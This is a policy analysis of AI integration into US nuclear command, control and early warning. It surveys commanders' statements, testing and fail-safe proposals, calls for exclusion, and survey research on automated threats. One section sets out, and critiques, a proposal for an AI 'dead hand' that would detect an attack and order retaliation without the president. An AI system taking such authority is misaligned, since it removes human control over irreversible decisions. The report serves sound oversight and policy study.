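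The clearest case for using AI to save minutes during an attack came from someone outside the command, Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who had also worked for the defence technology company Anduril. In a January 2025 debate described in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, she argued that every minute spent working out what is happening leaves the president one minute less to decide, so computers should do any pattern recognition or flight-path calculation that they can do faster than people. Her opponent, Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that set its policies on autonomous weapons, replied that there is no training data for nuclear war. Cotton's keynote and the press accounts of Correll's speech contain no estimate of how many minutes AI would save or how many false alarms it would prevent.

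### Where they draw the line

Cotton liked to explain his limits on AI by referring to *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a military computer called WOPR that nearly starts a nuclear war. He told reporters in August 2024 that they could visit STRATCOM and would not find a WOPR there. At CSIS that November, he said there never would be one.

His reason was that people would not understand the dynamics of a decision made by such a machine. He applied it to both conventional and nuclear weapons, and it applies equally to an opaque program that judges whether an attack is coming. In the film, before the computer tries to launch anything, it puts a simulated Soviet attack on the screens at NORAD, and the officers think it is real. Cotton's promise rules out a machine that launches missiles but still allows software that could mislead the people who launch them.

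The commanders' promises of a human in the loop leave a similar gap because they refer to different people doing different jobs. Cotton said in his keynote that the military must always keep "a human decision in the loop", but he didn't specify which decisions. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence, was also on the 2025 panel. The human he described was the president deciding whether to use the weapon, so his assurance doesn't cover any step before the president's briefing.

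Neuman gave the human a more limited role, which was to "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right". He said that AI is only as good as its data, and that if the data is corrupted there is no way to tell whether the output is sound. He gave this as his reason for keeping a person involved, but did not explain how that person would detect the corruption without a source independent of the software.

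Cotton came closest to acknowledging the problem when he called for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". For example, AI software might flag the movement of some Russian mobile missiles as abnormal. An analyst would put the flag in a summary, STRATCOM's team would raise its estimate of the risk, and the commander would brief the defence secretary. The software would have prompted that briefing even though a person approved every step and nobody installed AI in a nuclear command system. Wargaming tools could have more influence, because they also have to model how an adversary would react.

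In the same passage, Cotton asked for research into unexpected behaviour by AI models and into failures that spread from one model to another. STRATCOM was already developing its decision-support tools when he made the request. Rose thought robust testing, validation and oversight could reduce the risks. Neither specified what test results a tool would need before crews could rely on it, or who would decide that it had failed.

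### Speeches, testimony and contracts

Correll has talked about AI much less in the Senate than at conferences. When Senator Deb Fischer asked him in October 2025 about modernising NC3, including missile warning and tracking, he talked about mobility and a variety of signals and platforms. His written answers did mention an "automated and AI-ready" program, but it was meant to improve the military's picture of the electromagnetic environment, meaning the radio and radar signals around its forces. His opening statement as commander in March 2026, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026), named five threats, from cyberattacks to supply chains, but did not mention AI, which he described five months later as a possibly existential advantage.

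The audience probably explains much of the difference. The senators were considering the budget for submarines, bombers and missiles, while the August conference was for people who work on intelligence systems. But Cotton had raised AI in his own Senate testimony in March 2025, when he promised that a human would stay in the loop, so the audience cannot explain all of it.

Policy also changed between Correll's two appearances. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). A serving commander who expresses enthusiasm for AI after that date is partly stating government policy. However, Correll promised at his confirmation hearing to give senators his personal views when asked, even if they differed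 from the administration's.

Contracts and development projects are more specific than the speeches or the testimony. Northrop Grumman's tracking software and the Defense Innovation Unit's planned fusion technology involve the warning system much more directly than the uses Neuman and Rose described, though STRATCOM runs neither project. The projects do not prove that crews already rely on AI, but they are a better guide than the commanders' speeches to where it might first enter missile warning.

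## Analysts and former officials who want limited, tested use

A loose group of analysts, several of them former officials, wants to settle what tests AI must pass before it is used in nuclear systems. The commanders who want AI have not said publicly what those tests should be. The analysts would allow AI in these systems selectively, beginning with tasks where people can check its output without time pressure.

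*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, says a use of AI carries less risk when little is at stake, commercial firms already want the technology, people have time to review the output and clear criteria for judging it, and operators can isolate the system and limit the damage if it fails. The article adds that the risks depend on a country's nuclear posture. A government that might launch on warning has far less time to check a machine's output than one prepared to ride out an attack.

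### What the workshops agreed

The fullest account of this position comes from two workshops that the Federation of American Scientists ran in Washington, in February 2025 and on 10 February 2026. The second was twice as large, with more than 60 participants, some of them from industry. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, spoke to them. The Federation's summary of the second workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), ends with policy options that individual participants did not necessarily endorse. The Future of Life Institute paid for both workshops, and neither summary gives the number of participants who held each view.

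Both groups agreed that AI is already part of NC3. The 2025 participants placed it mainly in early warning and signals processing. Seven months later, however, Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The two statements are compatible only if they use "AI" differently. The workshop counted old rule-based programs, while Shanahan probably meant newer software that learns from data. An official who cites AI's long record in missile warning may therefore be describing the older programs rather than the newer software.

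In 2025 the participants agreed that AI for maintenance carried little risk and could make nuclear weapons safer. They were much more worried about AI for rapid decision support. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, gave part of the reason in a paper for the 2026 workshop, writing that nuclear maintenance and logistics resemble civilian work, so there is experience to draw on. He thought AI might prevent mistakes like the Air Force's mishandling of nuclear weapons in 2007.

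Applying the workshops' criteria to four tasks shows how the risks differ:

| Task for AI | Time to check the output | Real cases to test it on | What an error could cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict equipment failures | Usually days or weeks | Many repair records | A wasted inspection or a late repair |
| Sort satellite images | Often hours or longer | Many images | A missed or misidentified site |
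| Combine sensor data on a launch | Minutes | Many launches, but no nuclear missile attack | A false alarm or a missed attack |
| Advise a president under attack | Minutes | None | A mistaken decision about nuclear war |

People who favour selective use disagree about early warning, which is hard to judge because the data are good but time is short. The 2025 participants called it lower-stakes when the software was rule-based. Long went further, judging that AI would add only a modest risk of false alarms to a system that is already semi-automated. However, a risk assessment memo published by the federation groups early warning with decision support as a use with much higher stakes. Neither Long nor the memo gave error rates.

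Long suggested that warning software quickly take account of intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness and patrols, but this could also increase the danger. If Russia had raised its alert level, such software might treat a spurious missile track as more credible when a false alarm would be most dangerous. The readiness data would improve the assessment only if commanders could still see what the sensors alone showed.

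The federation also recommended comparing AI with other ways to achieve the same benefit, including changes in doctrine and simpler technical upgrades. For example, if the aim is to give a president more time, a decision not to launch on warning would provide more of it than any software could. At the 2026 workshop, one panellist defended delay, arguing that slow human diplomacy can calm a crisis.

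### AI upstream of the launch decision

Many supporters of selective use think that a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, which the United States and China both endorsed in 2024, misses the larger problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate the launch decision, partly because there is so little data to train a machine to make it. It warns that AI could make people more likely to choose war, through arms racing, miscalculation or the speed of machines. Two former officials, Pranay Vaddi of the National Security Council and Chris McGuire of the State Department, also discussed what the ban leaves out on ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Nukes and AI*. The episode's outline calls the agreement with China "only the starting point".

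Shanahan makes the most detailed case. A president acts on beliefs about what is happening, and those beliefs depend on much more than the official nuclear systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could. Among these, Shanahan includes the image recognition in Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting effort, and language models that help staff define a problem. Rules about launch authority don't cover any of these.

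Errors can also spread from one system to the next. Suppose an image-recognition model mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for mobile missile launchers. A language model that summarises the day's intelligence repeats the label as fact, and a forecasting tool that uses the summary raises its estimate of the chance of an attack. The officer briefing the president has three products that seem to agree, but all three are based on the same misread photograph.

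The president might not know that AI had contributed to any of them. Shanahan wants leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option. He also wants senior military and intelligence leaders to study, with help from companies and universities, how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions. In the example, disclosure would help only if each product included a record of its sources. Otherwise the officer would learn that AI had been involved but not that the three products shared an error.

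Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that when people imagine a human "in the loop", they usually think of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a missile alarm to be false in 1983. Unlike Petrov, a leader whose information about a crisis has all passed through AI may have no single alarm to question.

How software presents a finding can matter too. In a background paper for the 2025 workshop, Jon Wolfsthal, who then directed the federation's work on global risk, compared two displays that could be based on the same evidence, a green box reading "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected".

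Software from Rhombus Power, a company that retired General Stanley McChrystal advises, shows how upstream AI might work in practice. It forecasts military events, and 25,000 of its roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023 were accurate, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. This 78 percent success rate means little without information on how difficult the predictions were and how well analysts would have done. The company says its software also helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation, although it looked like it.

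The New Republic's main concern is "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes to stop missiles before they take off. A wrong forecast could prompt the United States to attack another country's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. A ban on AI launch decisions would not prevent such an attack, because no one would have ordered a nuclear launch.

There is less evidence about how often upstream errors would reach a president. Intelligence agencies misread adversaries long before they had AI, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects AI adds may differ little from those of the past. His argument also complicates selective use, because ranking tasks by risk works only if their outputs stay separate, and an image labelled for a routine report can end up in a nuclear briefing. To address this, the federation proposed "firebreaks" in 2026, which would bar a tool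 from moving to a more sensitive job without new review, testing and authorisation.

Long's paper shows why such barriers would be hard to place. The president already has a printed binder of reference material on nuclear options, known as the Black Book. Long imagined putting it on a tablet, adding links to databases, letting the software infer what the president wanted to know and finally having it recommend a course of action. Each change looks reasonable, but together they turn a reference book into a system that advises the president. A barrier would probably belong before the software starts inferring what the president wants to know, because from then on it selects the evidence.

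### Shanahan's warning from the Iran war

A few months into the 2026 war with Iran, Shanahan described how military AI can go wrong, in a discussion the Council on Foreign Relations published as *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. The Pentagon had connected Anthropic's Claude to Maven, which drew on about 170 information sources. Shanahan was not convinced that anyone had independently evaluated the most advanced commercial models before the military used them in combat, although the companies themselves had recommended such evaluations. He wanted a period of experimentation first. He also feared that pressure to find more targets would lead people to approve them without proper review.

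He also warned that a model's performance drifts as it encounters new data in the field, so it needs regular updates. He was talking about underwater vehicles, but the problem would also affect missile warning. A classifier trained on older launches could mislabel a new hypersonic missile. If engineers updated it, crews would be using a different version from the one that passed its tests, so a single certification would not be enough.

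On 28 February, during the war, an American strike hit a school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites it as a case of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them, but Shanahan, who stressed that he had few facts, thought that people had failed to notice that a site listed as a military facility now contained a school. If he is right, a more accurate targeting model using the same outdated record could have repeated the mistake, while software that also checked public maps might have caught it.

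Shanahan does not think machines should have to be infallible. He wants the military to compare the performance of people alone, the software alone and the two together. For a warning system, the comparison would show whether AI helped a crew or only gave it more to check.

### The proposed safeguards

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, which rates early warning as high-stakes, sets out three kinds of test. Evaluators would use realistic and, if necessary, secret data to measure how often a model invents information. They would observe operators using the model while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether the operators trusted it too much. They would also stage attacks on the system to see how the software and its operators responded.

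STRATCOM would write the framework with the research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. The memo would also give DARPA and the AI office a role in the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates work on the arsenal.

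This arrangement has weaknesses for missile warning. STRATCOM would help write the rules, apply them and use the approved tools. The memo also gives no role to Space Command, which now runs the warning sensors. Inventing information is a serious fault in a language model, but a missile classifier is more likely to fail by mislabeling a real object.

The 2026 workshop's proposal for testing covers that failure better. Tests would examine false alarms, reliability, drift, cybersecurity, deliberate manipulation, and how well people and software perform together. Participants described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so each use would need its own tests. Military operators, evaluators, developers and the national laboratories would need secure ways to work together, and Congress could require reports. The proposal does not name an evaluator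 with the power to reject a system.

Even independent evaluators would struggle to prove that a warning tool was reliable enough. Suppose a classifier labelled 3,000 recorded launches without an error. Its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a centre that handled 30 missiles a day would get a wrong label about once a month. Other sensors and crews might catch the error, so the tests need to cover the whole warning process.

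The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants to update an older safeguard, the fail-safe review. Its *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes these as periodic, comprehensive examinations of a country's nuclear systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. Typical protections include coded locks on weapons and the rule that no one person can launch or detonate one. In December 2021, Congress passed a law requiring the defence secretary to charter independent reviewers for an American review, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe Meeting Summaries and Related Documents*. The reviewers finished in 2024. Their review was the first of its kind in more than 30 years and covered all US nuclear systems, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Advances Global Nuclear Fail-Safe in Beijing*.

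Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues in the organisation's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that fail-safe reviews should cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems largely behaved as designed, that engineers could test them adequately and that human judgement remained central. She thinks AI may invalidate all three assumptions. She wants governments to find out where their nuclear systems, including intelligence and cyber operations, use AI and what vulnerabilities it creates. Each nuclear-armed state could do this alone, without negotiating a treaty or revealing secrets to a rival.

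This approach is hard to apply to warning systems. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) defines fail-safe as ensuring that a component can fail without catastrophic consequences. A lock on a bomb can fail safely by staying locked, but a warning system has no equally safe setting, because silence could hide an attack and a false alarm could start a war. The most practical equivalent is the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's proposal that early warning should still work if its AI fails or becomes unavailable. Crews would have to keep the skills to run it without AI, which participants in the 2025 workshop feared they might lose.

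### Whether there is time to wait

For now, the Pentagon seems to be in less of a hurry than the commanders' speeches suggest. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Defense Department. Work continued on some uses, such as cybersecurity for NC3, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. If Shanahan is right, this is only partly reassuring, because AI used for intelligence and planning can influence nuclear decisions even if it wasn't built for nuclear operations.

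Their judgement may also become outdated quickly. Correll's speech about AI's "existential" advantage came two months later, and the Defense Innovation Unit announced its plans for combining warning data the month after that. The New Republic found job advertisements from General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin for AI engineers to work at STRATCOM. The advertisements show that these contractors expect to do AI work there, but not that AI is helping crews judge attacks.

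The commanders have not answered the safeguard proposals point by point, but their case for AI implies that delay has its own risks. A crew that waits years for a better filter has to keep working with the old one and its mistakes. Much of the evidence that delay is risky comes from Hays, who says that many parts of NC3 began as analogue technology and are only now becoming digital, while China is deploying weapons that threaten the satellites NC3 depends on. In his 2025 testimony, Cotton presented new digital engineering tools as an opportunity to bring AI into the nuclear systems.

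This is a strong argument for replacing old equipment but a weaker one for installing AI before it has passed its tests, because a failing radar needs repair whatever software analyses its data. Participants in the 2025 workshop saw the network's age as an opportunity to decide where AI belonged while engineers were still designing the new systems. Correll expects those designs to serve for decades, so even someone who would not yet use AI has reason to leave room for it. Commanders would face the hardest choice if a new missile proved too advanced for the existing software before the replacement had passed its tests. They would then have to weigh the known failures of the old system against the unknown failures of the new one, and neither they nor the workshops' participants have publicly said how large a risk they would accept.

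## Those who would keep AI out, and those who would automate retaliation

Two smaller groups reject limited, tested use. One wants to keep AI out of nuclear warning and command altogether, and the other wants a machine that could order retaliation if the president ran out of time to do so.

### The case for exclusion

The clearest official support for keeping AI out comes from Britain's House of Lords. In December 2023, its committee on AI in weapon systems recommended that the government lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The committee feared that AI could spur arms races or make states more likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, on purpose or by accident. It also thought that "compressed time for decision-making" might lead governments to misunderstand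 each other, according to a passage quoted in Drone Wars' *Proceed with caution* (2023).

The committee accepted that AI could improve early-warning systems' ability to detect threats and help analysts fend off cyberattacks, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. It was proposing to give up some of that benefit, though how much is less clear. Its chair, Lord Lisvane, told Army Technology that AI-enabled intelligence gathering might feed into political and military decisions, and that the committee's concern was the risk of escalation from "consigning decisions" to AI. A ban based on that distinction might still allow many intelligence tools.

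Most campaigners have asked for less than the Lords did. In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attended an assembly on AI and nuclear war at the Vatican (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). Their declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. That wording would let a government keep any use it considered careful. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, signed the declaration (The Elders, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026).

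*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* recommends a moratorium because cutting-edge models, including language models, are opaque and unreliable. Governments without nuclear weapons have also pressed for human control, including at the United Nations, but SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions. No survey has measured how many American officials support excluding AI. The closest figure comes from IST, where 12 of 42 people said the risks of AI in NC3 clearly outweighed the benefits, though they may not want a ban.

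The best argument for keeping AI out begins with the damage a mistake could do. Engineers usually improve software by releasing it, watching it fail and fixing it, but a nuclear war could leave nobody to fix anything. "For some failures, there may not be a second chance," Shanahan said in a September 2026 speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*. He wants strict limits on AI but has not called for a ban.

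Testing cannot fully make up for this, because nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack in which the enemy is also jamming radars and cutting communications. An enemy could also design its attack to exploit the software's weaknesses. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) explained that attackers can craft data that makes a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence, or tamper with the examples it learns from. They concluded that machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control. That judgement is seven years old and does not rule out software that only advises.

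Supporters of exclusion reply that advice can turn into a decision without anyone intending it. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, a campaign group, told the Vatican assembly that faster processing could weaken human oversight of both nuclear decisions and the plans behind them. Advocates of limited use would put barriers between safer and riskier tasks, but Austin Long's example of the president's tablet shows how a series of reasonable steps could get past those barriers. A complete ban has no such steps, which is its main advantage over a list of approved uses.

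### What exclusion would give up

A complete ban would come too late to keep automation out of much of the warning system. Horowitz and his co-authors noted that by 2019 many countries had already automated parts of early warning, command and missile targeting, mostly with rule-based software. If a treaty counted that software as AI, crews would have to remove programs they have relied on for decades. If it covered only machine learning, negotiators would have to define the term precisely enough to apply it to secret systems. STRATCOM would also have to undo recent work. Kimball quoted its commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission".

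Keeping AI out might also leave countries with worse early warning. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. Agahi thinks AI could improve how crews verify information and present it to leaders. The size of these benefits is disputed, but all five major nuclear powers see value in using AI to detect threats early, so none has an obvious reason to sign a ban.

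Even a ban that every country obeyed would not cover the conventional command systems and surveillance that worry Shanahan most. Covering them would mean banning AI from much of military intelligence, which the Lords did not propose.

A moratorium on language models and other opaque software is easier to defend. There is no public evidence that crews rely on such models to judge an attack, so governments would have little to remove. They could also keep the older filters. But a moratorium would only postpone the argument about which tests the software must pass before the moratorium is lifted.

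### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther, a deterrence researcher, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired colonel, share the Lords' worry about the shortage of time but reach the opposite conclusion. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they argued that the United States might need an AI system that detects a nuclear attack, chooses a response the president has already approved and orders the forces to carry it out.

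Lowther and McGiffin call the underlying problem "attack-time compression". Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. They quote an engineer at RAND, a research organisation, who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could be worse, because the warning system might not detect them until they were close. An enemy might use them to destroy the command network before the main attack.

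A president can respond before impact only if the warning time is longer than the time needed to confirm the attack, choose a response and get the order to the forces. If it is shorter, an enemy might hope to kill the president and destroy many American weapons before anyone could order retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin want to remove that hope by automating retaliation. They reason that an enemy who knows retaliation is certain gains nothing by striking quickly, so the system should never have to be used.

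Lowther and McGiffin considered other solutions but saw serious drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for instance by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they too had little time to respond and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin also acknowledged weaknesses in their own idea. They called AI "no panacea" and noted that a machine can learn the board game Go by repetition but cannot learn nuclear war that way.

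Lowther and McGiffin gave more detail five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). In the system they describe, a newly elected president would study possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up warning and show the president the response already chosen for the attack that best matched the real one. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorise it without the president. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy so.

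Lowther and McGiffin say that this avoids giving AI decision-making authority, because the president has made the choices in advance. But in automatic mode, the machine still judges whether an attack is happening. The proposal therefore hands the machine all of threat assessment, which most other proposals try hardest to keep under human control. It also leaves the machine to choose the "closest" response to an attack that nobody foresaw, or to a launch that the enemy's leaders never ordered.

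Their main safeguard is to have several differently designed algorithms check each step and to call in a person if they disagree. If three programs each made one mistake in 1,000 launches, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be wrong only once in a billion launches. However, programs that read the same infrared data may all make the same mistake, unlike the separate sensors of dual phenomenology, which Lowther and McGiffin cite as a model. Calling in a person also takes up time, and the system was meant to address a shortage of time.

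The manual mode is less radical. A president has under ten minutes to decide, and Lowther and McGiffin write that presidents do not take part in the exercises that would prepare them. Having presidents think through possible attacks in peacetime would help prepare them and would not require AI.

### The Soviet precedent

The usual precedent for a dead hand is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War to ensure it could retaliate if an American strike killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how much of it was automatic.

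Lowther and McGiffin (2024) write that Perimeter, once switched on, stays in constant contact with the leadership. If contact is lost, it treats the leaders as dead and launches missiles that transmit authorisation codes to the nuclear forces, which then fire. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) instead describes a system that left the launch decision to a person. Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official, who still had to decide whether to fire. Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 article adds that Soviet leaders meant to activate Perimeter only if they feared losing control of their forces.

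Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it. There is no public account of whether the improvements include modern AI.

Perimeter is a weaker precedent for the American proposal than the shared nickname suggests. A Soviet leader who trusted it could wait after an alarm, because retaliation would follow even if the alarm was real and the leader died. Lowther and McGiffin themselves write that it may have let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike. Their system in automatic mode would respond to incoming weapons before they landed, so it could retaliate after a false alarm before the lack of explosions showed that the alarm was false.

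### How British politicians and citizens reacted to automated threats

Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the 2019 study, tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. They surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of the UK Parliament in October 2024.

All participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants then read that he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe if NATO does so. In one version of this threat, humans keep control of the weapons. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems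 detect NATO missiles or aircraft, and British and American intelligence have confirmed that the AI system is switched on. Each citizen read one version of the nuclear threat, while the MPs read both in random order.

In the 2023 survey, automation raised citizens' average estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by about 12 percentage points. The share "strongly opposed" to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. Some of these effects may have come from the wording, since respondents given the automated version read that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. When Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that line in 2024, citizens still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

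The MPs, who also read the milder wording, were harder to frighten:

| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat under human control | Automated nuclear threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by accident | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

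Automating the threat made no significant difference to whether MPs believed it, but support for defying it was about nine percentage points lower when it was automated, equivalent to ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. Backing down from a machine might also be easier to explain to voters.

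Threats had drawbacks for the country making them. In the 2023 survey, an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, made citizens see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly add to these effects, but it raised citizens' estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. It did not significantly change MPs' estimates, perhaps because they assumed that a government would test such a system first. But fear of an accident may help the country making the threat, since it gives the other side another reason to back down.

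These results give Lowther and McGiffin only limited support. In the scenario, an aggressor is trying to keep territory it has seized, and a nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be close to suicidal. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack on one's own country is already believable, so automation can add less credibility. British MPs' answers are also weak evidence of how leaders in Moscow or Beijing would react to an automated American system.

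Real governments would not be as certain as the participants were that a threat was automated. States are unlikely to show each other their launch software, and any state that could gain from threatening automated retaliation has a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think such claims may be more believable from autocrats who distrust their own officers. By the same reasoning, an American president might struggle to convince an enemy that retaliation was really automated, and the United States would then risk an accident without the benefit of deterrence.

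### When the alarm is false

The main objection to automated retaliation is that it could turn a false alarm into a war. People caught several false warnings during the Cold War, but in automatic mode they would be involved only if the algorithms disagreed.

Automating retaliation would be dangerous even with very accurate software. Suppose the software mistook one missile launch in a million for an attack on the United States, and its sensors detected 30 launches a day. In a year of running in automatic mode, it would have about a one percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Nobody could verify that error rate, because doing so with 95 percent confidence would take about three million launches without a mistake, or more than 270 years of data. Lowther and McGiffin would use automatic mode only in a crisis, which would reduce the time at risk. But in a crisis, rivals also disperse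 their missiles and interfere with each other's sensors, so past error rates would be a poor guide.

Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state or terrorist group could hack an automated system to start a war between its enemies. According to written evidence to the Lords committee, AI could be used to "spoof, hack or even deepfake" early-warning systems. In the same submission, dead hands are judged to involve far too much uncertainty, though they might look tempting.

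Automated retaliation has little visible support among officials. Air Force and Space Force officers told TWZ that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons, and Cotton had already promised that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR. Among analysts, O'Brien (2019) replied to the original article within a month, arguing in *Whither Skynet?* that the idea should "remain a dead issue". Schwartz and Horowitz, whose results suggest that automated threats can work, still advise NATO countries not to make them.

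They would rather strengthen the forces that could retaliate after an attack, because a country confident of striking back has less reason to automate. The Nobel laureates' assembly also wants to reduce the underlying pressure, and asked nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launch on warning. Lowther and McGiffin considered a similar approach in 2019 and objected that the United States would have to accept many deaths, possibly including its leaders', before responding. But automated retaliation would not stop the incoming missiles either, so it could prevent those deaths only if the enemy believed in the system and was deterred from attacking.

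## What China, Russia and other nuclear-armed states say and have agreed

The United States, Britain, France and China have publicly promised that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. When the UN General Assembly took note of such promises in December 2025, it named these four countries but not Russia, the only other nuclear-weapon state recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Some of the promises cover more of the work before a launch decision than others. None specifies what a person must check before a leader hears that an attack is under way.

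### The pledges of 2022 and 2024

The American pledge grew out of a 2021 recommendation by the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalled on ChinaTalk that he suggested such a pledge in mid-2021. Defense Department officials found it "weird", he said, because they could not see why anyone would use AI that way. He thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, more or less because officials had bigger disputes to settle.

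In the review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted looser versions the same year, promising "human control and involvement" in such actions. An officer who watches a system and can interrupt it is arguably involved, even if the system does not wait for approval.

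Washington then spent about two years trying to get a similar statement from Beijing. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement. The two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of their meeting. Even that was unusual, since Chinese officials rarely say anything about nuclear policy, according to McGuire. Scharre and Depp call the statement a "valuable first step" but describe overall progress since 2024 as modest.

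The United States kept to the broader pledge after its change of president. In October 2025 France told the UN, speaking also for Britain and the United States, that all three remained committed to human control of actions "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), uses the looser European wording.

### The UN resolution and its opponents

The three governments were explaining their votes against a resolution on the same subject. Mexico had begun consultations on the text in July 2025 and presented it that October to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Mexican delegate stressed that the resolution created no new mechanism or process, according to the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

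On 1 December, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that is not legally binding. Members demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI. They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this and stating that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. They also put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session.

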